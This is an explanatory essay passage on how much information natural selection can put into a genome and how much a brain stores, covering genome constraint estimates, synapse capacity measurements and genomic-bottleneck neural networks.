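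Yudkowsky assumed that in each generation, mammals undergo about one bit of selection and each DNA base has a 10^−8 chance of mutating. Selection could then protect only about 10^8 bases. At two bits per base, that is 25 megabytes, compared with about 750 megabytes for the 3 billion bases of the human genome.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it gave a different result. Each pair of parents had four children, and the better half of the population survived. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tested populations of 1,000 with 1,000 positions per genome, at mutation rates from 3% to 14%. The number of working positions that selection could maintain was proportional to 1/u² instead of 1/u, where u is the mutation rate, so halving the mutation rate quadrupled that number. At a mutation rate of 0.5%, selection maintained about 947 of the 1,000 positions.

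A summary on the forum LessWrong explains that the flaw was to assume that one death removes only one mutation. With random mating, some individuals inherit many more harmful mutations than others, and their deaths remove many at once. If the average individual has M harmful mutations, the standard deviation is about √M, and removing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by 0.8√M.

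If all 3 billion bases of a genome mattered, a mutation rate of 10^−8 would add 30 harmful mutations per genome each generation. Selection would remove as many once 0.8√M reached 30, which happens when M is about 1,400. The population could therefore remain stable with less than one base in 2 million damaged. This is a best case, because it assumes that all mutations are equally harmful, that they recombine freely and that the worse half always dies.

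Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but not the view that evolution is slow and has some upper limit on complexity. Without recombination, the number of positions that selection can protect from mutation is still roughly proportional to 1/u, where u is the mutation rate per position. The human genome's roughly 25,000 protein-coding genes would fit into 25 megabytes, but they would also fit within any higher limit, so they don't support that particular number.

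The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objected in the comments that a genome can contain many more useful bases than selection has supplied bits, because one mutation can copy a whole gene. Yudkowsky agreed that this gets around a limit on the speed of evolution. But every useful base in the copy can mutate, so selection still has to protect it.

### Breeding as a communication channel

*Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (Watkins, 2008) derives the 1/u² rule from a thought experiment. Alice is in prison and wants to send Bob a message. Her only means is to catch wild fruit flies and choose which ones breed. After many generations she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information Alice can send this way is the capacity of selection to write information into a genome.

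Bob is allowed to catch only one fly because every member of a species carries the information needed to build it. If he could catch many, Alice could send a message in a single generation by choosing the mixture of flies she released, without breeding a new variety.

In the mathematical version, Alice picks an ideal genome of zeros and ones, and in each generation she breeds the half of the population that matches it best. Each position in a child's genome comes from a randomly chosen parent, and mutation flips it with probability u. If the genome has up to about 0.69/u positions (690 bits when u is 0.001), more than half of the children have no new mutations, so Alice can keep the whole population identical to her ideal.

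Longer genomes can carry much more information, even though selection controls each position only weakly. With a million positions and the same mutation rate, Watkins's formula implies that each position matches the ideal about 69% of the time in a large population. That is 0.1 bits per position, or about 100,000 bits for the whole genome. The maximum is about 0.115/u² bits. For asexual populations, the capacity is proportional to only log(N)/u, where N is the population size. In Watkins's simulations, sexual reproduction with two parents per child gave a somewhat lower capacity than the formula, which assumes mixing among all parents.

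These figures are totals that selection can maintain indefinitely, not gains per generation. The 1/u² rule also requires a population of more than about 1/(4u), which is 25 million individuals at a mutation rate of 10^−8. This is far above the effective population size of about 10,000 that Hledík and colleagues use for humans. Effective population size is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift.

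### Measuring selection against drift

The work of Hledík and colleagues applies to populations of any size. They imagine the same population evolving many times, with and without selection, and calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of outcomes. If ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) its probability without, the information is

D = sum over outcomes of ψ(u) × log2(ψ(u)/φ(u)).

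The outcome can be the frequencies of all genotypes in the population, the genotype of one randomly chosen individual, or that individual's phenotype, meaning its visible traits. The information about the population's genotype frequencies is always at least as large as the information about the individual's genotype, which is at least as large as the information about its phenotype.

This order follows from the data processing inequality. Information about selection can be lost, but not gained, when one individual is drawn at random from a population and when a body develops from its genes. For example, suppose drift would leave every population with only allele A or only allele B, with equal probability, and selection instead keeps an even mixture of the two. A randomly chosen individual is equally likely to carry either allele in both cases, so selection has changed the populations greatly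 but added no information about the individual's genotype. Information can also be lost during development because different genotypes can produce the same phenotype.

The phenotype measure differs from Worden's, which is based on how narrow a trait's distribution has become. If a species' average body weight doubled while its spread stayed the same, Worden's formula would give no gain for that trait, but the KL divergence would be large if drift alone would rarely have produced such body weights.

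### The limit per generation

To limit how fast this information can grow, Hledík and colleagues treat each generation as a series of random draws of parents. Without selection, the chance of drawing genotype g is its frequency x. With selection, the chance is x × w, where w is its fitness divided by the population's average. The KL divergence for one draw is

C = sum over genotypes of x × w × log2(w),

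which they call the cost of selection. If half of the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, w is 0 or 2, and C is 1 bit. The value of C is never more than log2(best fitness / average fitness), the cost for one generation in Haldane's calculation.

Producing N asexual offspring takes N draws, so the population can gain at most N × C bits per generation. With sexual reproduction, each child has two parents, which doubles the limit to 2N × C. For 1,000 asexual individuals and a cost C of 1 bit, the limit is 1,000 bits, close to the 995 bits needed to specify which half survives. The same limit applies to the total information gained about genotypes or about phenotypes, since neither can exceed the information gained about the population.

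The limit can be far above the actual gain. From the first generation, selection changes the paths a population could take, but only the difference it makes to the endpoints counts as information gained. A population at equilibrium gains no information, although selection still removes new mutations, which keeps raising the limit. The limits on noisy gradient descent have the same weakness.

### Why weak selection is efficient

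A population gains the most information per unit of selection cost when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one of 100 individuals carries a single copy of a beneficial allele. To guarantee fixation, only that individual can reproduce, so the cost and the information gained are both log2(100) = 6.6 bits. The same cost could have yielded up to 664 bits. Most of the cost comes from making the allele spread in one generation, which almost never happens by drift and doesn't affect which allele the population ends up with. With weak selection, the allele spreads along nearly the same paths as it would by drift, and the population can gain close to 100 bits per unit of cost. Kimura's and Worden's limits are much lower because they leave out drift and so describe the case where each bit gained has a high cost.

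Fruit of Preterition applies the formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, treating the change that selection makes to an allele's frequency as signal and drift as noise. If V is the variance in relative fitness, the signal for one allele can convey roughly ½ log2(1 + N × V) bits per generation. If that variance is split equally among d independently inherited genes, each gene has its own channel, and the total becomes (d/2) × log2(1 + N × V/d).

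The table applies this to a population of 10,000 asexual individuals with a fitness variance of 0.04. They exchange genes freely, but each has only one selected parent. The variance would be 0.04 if half of the population left 20% more offspring than average and the other half left 20% fewer.

| Genes that share the variance | Approximate limit (bits per generation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 27 |
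| 100 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 243 |
| 10,000 | 283 |

As the number of genes grows, the total approaches 289 bits, which is also N × C for this population. Pensia, Jog and Loh's limit for noisy training has the same form, with weights in place of genes.

Weak selection also maintains information more efficiently. Hledík and colleagues found that, for a gene with two alleles and a mutation rate of μ, strong selection maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost. In a population of N individuals, weak selection maintains up to N/(μ × (1 + 4Nμ)) bits per unit of cost. With 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.0001, that makes weak selection up to about 140 times more efficient. As selection gets stronger, its cost keeps rising, but the gene can't store more than one bit.

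They then simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, where each good allele raised fitness by 1%. Selection on each gene was so weak that the good allele occurred only about two-thirds of the time, which amounts to 0.088 bits per gene. Together, the genes maintained 88 bits of information about the trait they controlled, and this required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. When they removed recombination from a larger version, the population maintained less information for any given amount of selection. Very strong selection was also partly self-defeating, because removing individuals with bad alleles also removed the good alleles they carried.

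### Hundreds of bits per generation

Hledík and colleagues calculate that their limit would allow humans to gain up to 600 bits per generation, assuming an effective population of 10,000, two parents per child and a cost of 0.03 bits. That cost is about the same as the one in the table. Over a million generations, the population could gain 6 × 10^8 bits, or 10% of what the human genome's 3 billion bases could hold. At one bit per generation, it would gain only a million bits in that time.

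They think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore had a higher cost, and environmental changes could have reversed earlier gains. The calculation also assumes that all of the cost goes towards new information, but in real populations part of it goes towards removing harmful mutations.

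## Genome data: how much selected information organisms carry

DNA sequences give more direct evidence of how much information a genome holds than limits on the rate of gain do. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position has one of four bases (A, C, G or T), which takes at most 2 bits to specify, so the copy can hold at most about 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes. A person's second copy adds very little because it is so similar to the first.

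This ceiling, like a network's file size, depends only on length, so it would be the same for random DNA. Genome length is also a poor guide to an organism's complexity, since the lungfish genome is 60 times larger than the human one (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020, *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*).

### Which bases selection preserves

Mutations occur in both useful and useless DNA, but selection removes many of the harmful ones, so useful DNA differs less between species. Biologists measure this by lining up matching DNA from different species. Their baseline is ancestral repeats, the remains of DNA that copied itself around the genome before the species separated and that mostly has no function. They call DNA "constrained" if it has changed less than these repeats.

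Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked at where bases had been inserted or deleted. In useless DNA these changes occur at random, so long stretches without any are rare, but real genomes have more such stretches than chance would produce. Suppose insertions and deletions in useless DNA are 50 bases apart on average, and one of the surplus stretches is 400 bases long. The method subtracts 50 bases at each end, because the useful part probably has useless DNA on either side, and counts the other 300 as constrained.

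By this method, humans share 69 million constrained bases with mice, 101 million with dogs and 111 million with horses, whose DNA has diverged least from ours of the three. Species gain and lose useful DNA over time, so those that have diverged further share less of it. Extending the trend to zero divergence gives 253 million constrained bases in humans, or 8.2% of the genome (margin of error 7.1% to 9.2%). Only 2.2% of the genome has stayed constrained in both humans and mice since they separated.

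Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, compared base changes across 240 species. They estimated that at least 332 million human bases, or 10.7%, are constrained, though they could identify only 101 million of them individually. Chris Ponting, who also worked on the 2014 estimate, notes in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023) that the method did not account for known variation in mutation rates along the genome. Without that correction, a region that mutates slowly can look constrained when it isn't.

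Genetic differences between living people provide a separate check, because selection keeps harmful variants rare. Di, Ramesh and colleagues used these differences to study noncoding DNA, which doesn't encode proteins and makes up nearly all of the genome, in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025). They estimated that mutations in about 7% to 9% of noncoding DNA are harmful, most of them only weakly. Fewer than a fifth of these harmful mutations fell in the 5% of sites most conserved across species, which suggests that much of the useful DNA became useful fairly recently.

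### The dispute over 80%

In 2012 the ENCODE project, an effort to map the activity of human DNA, assigned a function to 80% of the genome. It counted DNA as functional if cells copy it into RNA, if certain proteins attach to it, or if it has particular chemical or structural features. A later ENCODE paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, defines functional elements by the molecules they specify or by biochemical activities that help regulate genes. Neither definition requires evidence that a change in the DNA would affect survival or reproduction.

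DNA can also be active by accident. Koonin (2016), in *The meaning of biological information*, suggests that cells copy nearly all their DNA into RNA at some level because selection in small populations is too weak to remove stray start signals. Christmas and colleagues checked 15.6 million sites where gene-regulating proteins attach to human DNA, and Ponting reports that 88% were not conserved. According to Rands and colleagues, the DNA most likely to be under selection, which is protein-coding DNA and the short sites that proteins actually touch, covers only 9% of the genome.

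The number of harmful mutations doesn't rule out a large functional share of the genome, although some critics argued that people would have too many if 80% were functional. The biologist Dan Graur compared the average person with an ideal person who had none. In Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' version of this calculation, the ideal person would be about five times as fit as average if 5% of the genome were functional, and 3,000 times as fit if 25% were. But they point out that no such person would ever exist. If each harmful mutation lowered fitness by 1%, the fittest of a billion people would be only 1.6 times as fit as average in the 5% case, and 7.4 times as fit even if the whole genome were functional. The case against 80% therefore rests mainly on comparisons of sequences.

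Those comparisons can miss DNA whose presence matters, whatever the order of its bases. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, calls this "indifferent" DNA, as opposed to "literal" DNA, in which the order of the bases matters. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants* found that selection removes most large structural changes in nematode worms, even those between genes. One possible reason is that some DNA acts as a spacer, which can have any sequence but must be roughly the right length.

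Spacer DNA whose length matters but whose sequence does not would considerably raise the share of the genome counted as functional, but it would add little information. Specifying that a spacer must be about 1,000 bases long takes perhaps ten bits, while specifying every base in it would take 2,000 bits.

### The information at one site

Even literal DNA usually contains less than 2 bits per base, because some changes do no harm. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, use a measure that Thomas Schneider and colleagues proposed in 1986:

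information at a site = 2 − H,

where H is the entropy of the bases found at that site in many sequences. Suppose the site has A in 80% of the sequences, G in 10%, and C and T in 5% each. The entropy is

0.8 × log2(1/0.8) + 0.1 × log2(1/0.1) + 2 × 0.05 × log2(1/0.05) = 1.02 bits,

which leaves 0.98 bits of information. The table compares this site with three others.

| A | G | C | T | Entropy (bits) | Information (bits) |
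|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 0 |

The formula gives the KL divergence from a reference distribution in which all four bases are equally common. If mutation alone produced 30% A, 30% T, 20% G and 20% C, the site in the example would hold only 0.80 bits.

The result also depends on which sequences are compared. At most positions, 1,000 people nearly all have the same base, even in useless DNA, because they inherited it from the same ancestors. Applied to their genomes, the formula would give nearly 2 bits almost everywhere. Koonin notes that an accurate estimate has to account for how the sequences are related.

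Adding up the information at each site separately can also miss some of it. In folded RNA, A pairs with U (RNA's version of T) and G pairs with C. If two positions always pair and all four pairings are equally common, each position looks random by itself and scores zero bits, but together they take only 4 of the 16 possible combinations, which is 2 bits of information.

Koonin and Parkhomchuk both estimate about 1 bit of information per base, though neither measured it directly. Koonin gets 1 bit for sites under selection by assuming that their entropy averages half the maximum. In *Information Theory of Genomes*, Parkhomchuk gets about 1 bit for highly functional regions of the human genome by fitting a curve that is assumed to reach 2 bits at its upper end.

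Another estimate starts from Graur's figure that 40% of mutations at functional sites are harmful, which Galeota-Sprung and colleagues also use. If 40% of these sites tolerated no change and the rest tolerated any change, functional sites would carry an average of 0.8 bits each. If the harmful changes were spread as evenly as possible, most sites would have just one harmful base among the three alternatives, and the average would be about 0.5 bits.

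### Adami's physical complexity

The physicist Christoph Adami uses the sum over all sites as a measure of a genome's complexity. For a genome with L positions, this "physical complexity" is

2L − (sum of the entropies at all L positions) bits.

Adami interprets this measure as information about the environment, because selection preserves the bases that work there. In 2000, Adami, Charles Ofria and Travis Collier used it to study digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete.

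*Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks* measures the information in simulated genomes with a four-letter code. The first genome had 2,000 positions, of which 880 were functional, but contained only about 72 bits, or 0.08 bits per functional position. Its descendants grew to nearly 60,000 positions and gained information. The simulated code differs from real DNA, but the result shows that counting functional positions can greatly overstate how much information they contain.

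The measure works properly only within one species. If one species always has A at a site and another always has G, each has 2 bits there, but pooling their sequences gives only 1 bit. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* therefore calculates the complexity of each species separately and adds the results.

### Mutation and Drake's rule

Mutation gradually erases this information. At a rate of 1.2 × 10^−8 per base, a child has about 77 new mutations across both copies of the genome. About six fall in the constrained 8.2%, and if 40% of those are harmful, each child has two or three new harmful mutations. *The Case for Junk DNA* cites estimates of 2.1 to 10.

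Without selection, about 1% of positions would change in 830,000 generations. Over that time, a site that began with 2 bits of information would lose about 0.1 bits (5%), because any of the three wrong bases might have replaced the right one.

Selection can add the most information when every site is random, and mutation then has none to destroy. When every site is already at 2 bits, selection can add nothing and mutation does the most damage. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk argue that the two balance at a level between these extremes. They propose that every species is close to the most information it can maintain at its mutation rate.

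They use this idea to explain Drake's rule, which says that within broad groups of organisms, the mutation rate per base is roughly inversely proportional to genome size. A genome ten times as long has about a tenth as many mutations per base, so the number of mutations per genome in each generation stays about the same.

In their simulation, each of 1,000 organisms made two imperfect copies of itself, and the half of the offspring closest to a preferred sequence survived. The researchers found the highest mutation rate at which the population could maintain a fixed average amount of information per site. Doubling the genome's length roughly halved that rate, as Drake's rule requires. When they lengthened the genome at a fixed mutation rate, the information per site fell but the total rose.

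If species are at this limit, a new adaptation must usually come with a loss of information elsewhere in the genome. The total can rise only if copying becomes more accurate or the genome spreads its information more thinly across sites. Some RNA viruses fit this account. The larger nidoviruses have an enzyme that helps control copying errors, which single-stranded RNA viruses with smaller genomes lack. Krakauer (2011) argues in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* that the energy available for repairing errors limits how much information a genome can reliably pass on.

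The simulation shows that Drake's rule would follow if genomes were full, but it doesn't show that they are. Wild *E. coli* have far less than one mutation per genome per generation. At that rate, the simulated organisms would all become identical, so mutation would not limit their information. Shadrin and Parkhomchuk suggest that bacteria need the extra accuracy to stay adapted to several changing environments.

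The simulation also leaves out recombination. By Watkins's 1/u² rule, a sexual species could maintain a genome 100 times as long if its mutation rate per base were a tenth as high, so it could tolerate ten times as many mutations per genome. The argument is therefore weaker for humans than for asexual microbes.

### A range for the human genome

The total for humans is the number of constrained bases multiplied by the information in each.

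| Constrained bases | Number | Total at 1 bit each | Total at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually identified by Christmas and colleagues | 101 million | 1.0 × 10^8 | 2.0 × 10^8 |
| Estimate by Rands and colleagues | 253 million | 2.5 × 10^8 | 5.1 × 10^8 |
| Minimum estimate by Christmas and colleagues | 332 million | 3.3 × 10^8 | 6.6 × 10^8 |

A reasonable central figure is 2.5 × 10^8 bits (about 32 megabytes), or 4% of the ceiling. The 2-bit column is probably too high, particularly for Rands and colleagues' estimate, because their method finds DNA that doesn't tolerate insertions or deletions, and some of its bases may still be free to change. At 0.5 bits per base, their estimate would give 1.3 × 10^8 bits.

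Several other considerations could shift the total:

- **Weak selection.** Di and colleagues count a mutation as harmful if it lowers fitness by more than 1 in 100,000. With an effective population of 10,000, drift nearly cancels selection that weak, and the site holds at most a few hundredths of a bit.
- **Duplicated genes.** A fresh copy of a gene adds no new information, but a site-by-site sum counts it twice.
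- **Interactions.** Bases that work only in certain combinations can hold information that the sum leaves out.
- **Bases that selection never chose.** Sequences that arose by chance and that selection merely protects, as in Peck and Waxman's model, also count towards the total.

The human total is still large compared with a bacterium's. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million bases, nearly all of them in genes, so at 1 bit each it holds 4 or 5 million bits. Koonin finds that, from viruses to animals, larger genomes contain more information in total but less per base.

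### Held now and ever selected

A genome contains no record of most of the information selection once maintained in it. The gene CMAH, for example, encodes an enzyme that modifies a sugar on cell surfaces. It works in other great apes, but a 92-base deletion disabled it in humans. Christmas and colleagues found that ten separate groups of mammals have lost the gene. Its loss protects against some infections but increases susceptibility to others, so selection may have favored the loss as well as the original gene.

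The turnover of constrained DNA gives a rough idea of how much humans have gained and lost since their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the constrained noncoding DNA turns over in about 127 million years. Protein-coding DNA takes about ten times as long, so it can be ignored here. If the split was 7 million years ago, the share replaced since then is

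1 − 2^(−7/127) = 3.7%.

About 220 million of the constrained bases are noncoding, so roughly 8 million would have become constrained since the split, and a similar number would have stopped being constrained. At 1 bit each, that is 8 million bits gained and 8 million lost. The net change is zero only because the model assumes a constant total.

The actual gain may be lower. The figure of 127 million years is based on a rate of 2.2 × 10^−9 changes per base per year, but the present human mutation rate is only about a fifth of that if a generation lasts 25 years. If turnover depends on the number of mutations rather than on time, the gain would be about 2 million bits. Both estimates of the gain are extrapolations to a much shorter period than Rands and colleagues studied. Their most closely related pair, mouse and rat, has diverged far more than humans and chimpanzees.

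Gains of 2 to 8 million bits over 280,000 generations come to roughly 7 to 30 bits per generation. That is above Worden's limit of about one bit and far below the 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues' limit would allow. It doesn't refute Worden's limit, because he counts information in visible traits. A single mutation can also turn a dozen existing bases into a working binding site, which constrains all of them at once.

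Over longer periods, the total amount of sequence ever selected exceeds the amount under selection in the genome now. At the 127-million-year rate, a lineage gains about 1.2 million constrained noncoding bases every million years. In 500 million years it would gain 600 million, nearly three times as many as humans have today. Much of this turnover may have replaced one sequence with another that does the same job. For example, many human DNA sequences that switch on genes in the heart are poorly conserved in mice but still work in the hearts of mouse embryos.

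## Genome, lifetime experience and synapses: three information budgets of a brain

A genome specifies how to build a brain that can learn to recognize faces and understand speech, mostly by changing its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain therefore has three information budgets: how much its genome can specify, how much it can learn from a lifetime of experience, and how much its synapses could hold.

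Suppose a tiny brain has 1,000 synapses, each either strong or weak, so they can store up to 1,000 bits. A 50-bit genome sets their starting strengths by a fixed rule, and the changes due to experience take 100 bits to describe. The finished brain then contains at most 150 bits of inherited and learned information. Adding the 1,000 bits of capacity would be double counting, because the synapses store those 150 bits. Using capacity as the measure would overstate what the brain knows, much as a network's file size overstates what the network has learned.

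### From synapse size to bits

At many synapses, the sending cell's axon passes signals to a spine, a small bulge on a branch (dendrite) of the receiving cell. Synapses on larger spines are generally stronger, so Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used spine size to estimate how many different strengths a synapse can have. They measured 287 spines in electron-microscope images of a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories.

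A wide range of sizes doesn't show that synapses store information, because the sizes could be random. So Bartol and colleagues looked for axons that had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals and belonged to the same receiving cell, so they should be the same size if experience sets their strength. They found 17 such pairs, including those in images from two other rats. The two spines in a pair typically differed in volume by only about 12%. Spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites were no more alike than random pairs.

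This precision determines how many sizes fit into the range. Bartol and colleagues spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer could assign a spine correctly 69% of the time, which made each size about 17% larger than the one before. The largest spine was 60 times the size of the smallest, so

number of sizes = log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26,

and log2(26) is about 4.7 bits.

Setting a strength this precisely takes time, because synapses often fail to pass on a signal. The researchers calculated that a synapse that responds to one signal in five would have to average over about 580 signals to match the observed precision, which takes nearly ten minutes at one signal per second.

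Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analyzed the same block of tissue differently. They sorted the spines by volume and started a new group whenever a spine differed too much from the smallest one in its group. This gave 24 groups, or at most 4.59 bits. Some groups contained more spines than others, which lowered the entropy to 4.1 bits. The new method is much less sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raised the number of groups from 24 to 25, compared with 26 to 39 under the older method.

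Both analyses rely on very few pairs, and Samavat and colleagues used only the ten from the main block. The 4.7-bit figure also ignores reading errors, although the observer would be wrong 31% of the time. We can roughly correct for this by treating the variation within pairs as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8.3%, and subtracting its entropy from the entropy of sizes spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale. This leaves about 3.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023) uses another method and finds 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volumes in rat hippocampus, and 1.9 to 3.4 bits across all the groups of spines it covers.

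The number also varies between parts of the hippocampus. In another layer, Samavat and colleagues (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, found only ten sizes, or 3 bits, even after stimulation had strengthened the synapses.

### How much all the synapses could hold

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, according to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*. That makes at least 10^14 synapses, which at 4.1 to 4.7 bits each could hold 4.1 to 4.7 × 10^14 bits. This is 50 to 60 terabytes, or 60 to 70 times the size of the example model's file. The article's headline figure is a quadrillion bytes, which would require about 17,000 connections per neuron at 4.7 bits per synapse.

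The number of synapses is more uncertain than the number of bits in each. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives a range of 10^13 to 10^15, and Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, notes that published counts vary widely. The calculation also assumes that synapses throughout the human brain are as precise as those in a small piece of rat hippocampus.

A synapse can store information in its location as well as its strength. If an axon could form a synapse at any of 1,000 sites, the site could convey 10 bits, twice as much as the strength. But *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) points out that only an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse could read all this information. The brain has to retrieve it through neural activity. Artificial networks also have to retrieve stored information through their activity,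 which is one reason a 16-bit weight stores only about 3.6 bits of random text.

Synapses can also store the same information more than once. In the matching pairs that Bartol and colleagues used, the size of the second spine adds very little information once the first is known, so counting 4.7 bits for each overstates the total. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) argues that neuroscience has had no established way to measure how much information connections store jointly. It derives approximate formulas for the mutual information between stored patterns and single synapses, pairs of synapses or larger groups, but only for a simplified type of memory network.

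The brain probably doesn't need its full capacity. The writer Gwern (2026) notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that people can do surprisingly well after losing half of the brain early in life. People also have the most connections in childhood, a time they later remember almost nothing about.

### What the senses deliver and what people keep

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses gather at least a billion bits per second, while behavior conveys only about 10. At 16 waking hours a day, a person has been awake for about 380 million seconds by age 18, and at a billion bits per second the senses would have gathered about 4 × 10^17 bits. Storing all this input at 4.7 bits per synapse would fill 10^14 synapses in about eight days.

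The figure for behavior counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing as an example. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. A fast typist produces about 10 characters per second. If each character carries only about 1 bit because context makes it predictable, the rate is about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for perception and memory tasks.

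At 10 bits per second, the total by age 18 is about 4 × 10^9 bits. The amount learned could be higher, because the brain may also adjust to patterns in what a person sees and hears without any task or decision. It could also be lower, because not all the information that passes through a person's behavior leaves a lasting trace.

Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person's lasting memory contains about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* recommends his approach because he measured what people remember instead of guessing how much their synapses hold. Memory test results can be converted into bits much as a model's loss can. If someone can always tell which of two pictures they saw before, each answer shows at least one bit of memory. If they are right 90% of the time, each answer shows about 0.53 bits. Such tests can miss skills such as walking, and knowledge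 they don't cover.

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an average adult knows about English. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, most of it about the meanings of words and very little about grammar.

| What the estimate counts | Bits per waking second | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensory input | At least 10^9 | 4 × 10^17 by age 18 |
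| Information in behavior | About 10 | 4 × 10^9 by age 18 |
| Lasting memory (Landauer) | About 0.7 | 10^9 over 70 years |
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | About 0.03 | 1.25 × 10^7 by age 18 |

A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have encountered roughly 200 million by adulthood. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the example model's training text was 60,000 times as long. The 12.5 million bits come to about 0.06 bits per word encountered, although children also learn what words mean by seeing the things people talk about.

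Gwern rejects the argument, based on the raw sensory figure, that humans learn from as much data as language models do, because most sensory input is redundant. Someone looking at a screen in a quiet room receives nearly the same image from one second to the next. Attempts to measure the useful content of images, video or sound usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or thousand tokens, and small models learn it easily. Gwern also points out that if intelligence depended on the number of bits received, losing a major sense should greatly reduce it, yet blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

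The argument about redundancy is convincing, and much of the input that isn't redundant may be unpredictable detail, as in the images from the epiplexity experiments. The evidence from blind and deaf people concerns their abilities and doesn't measure how much they have stored. Gwern notes that they do worse on language tasks, so the type of input affects what people learn.

### A large network from a small genome

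The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which allow about 90,000 possible connections. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, easily enough to list every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) estimates that listing the connections of the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times what the human genome can hold. The human genome therefore has to contain rules for wiring the brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors" is equally short for a hundred neurons and for a billion.

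Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether short rules can also produce networks with specific skills. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label, somewhat like the molecules on a real neuron's surface that guide its connections. The genomic network calculated the weight between every pair of neurons from their labels.

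The researchers trained the two networks in turn:

1. They trained the large network briefly on a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits.
2. They trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could.
3. They used the genomic network's approximate weights as the large network's new starting point, and repeated the process 500 times.

They then tested large networks generated this way before any further training. The table gives the networks' accuracy on new images. Networks with random weights scored about 10%.

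| Task | Weights in the large network | Times fewer in the genomic network | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,000 | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,000 | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92 | 76% | 89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 361 | 56% | 89% |

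In the video game BeamRider, the generated network still played well from the start when the genomic network was about 3,500 times smaller. In a control test with digits, shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so accuracy depended on where each weight was placed, not just on the overall mix of weight values.

These compression factors compare numbers of weights, not bits. The genomic network in the first row has 1,973 weights, which take up about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Lotfi and colleagues found a much smaller code, of 0.38 kilobytes, for a different digit-reading network in 2022, so the experiment doesn't show the minimum information the task requires.

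The generated networks started with higher accuracy but didn't learn faster. On the photographs, their accuracy improved at the same rate as that of a random network that had reached the same level. But the generated first layers were useful for a related task. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to read house numbers, a generated first layer brought accuracy to 50% in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a first layer copied directly from a trained network. The weights generated for handwritten digits, however, slightly slowed learning to recognize clothes.

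*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression in networks that process sequences. On two tasks, the generated weights worked as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible.

The results show that a short description can be enough for a large network to have a skill from the start, but not that natural selection could find such a description. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks and passed learned weights back into the "genome", as if children could inherit what their parents had learned. They acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic.

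It is also unclear how far the compression would extend, because the tests covered one narrow task at a time. In principle, the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, since doubling that number adds one binary digit to each label, but unique labels don't guarantee that a short rule can produce useful connections.

### Selecting a starting point for learning

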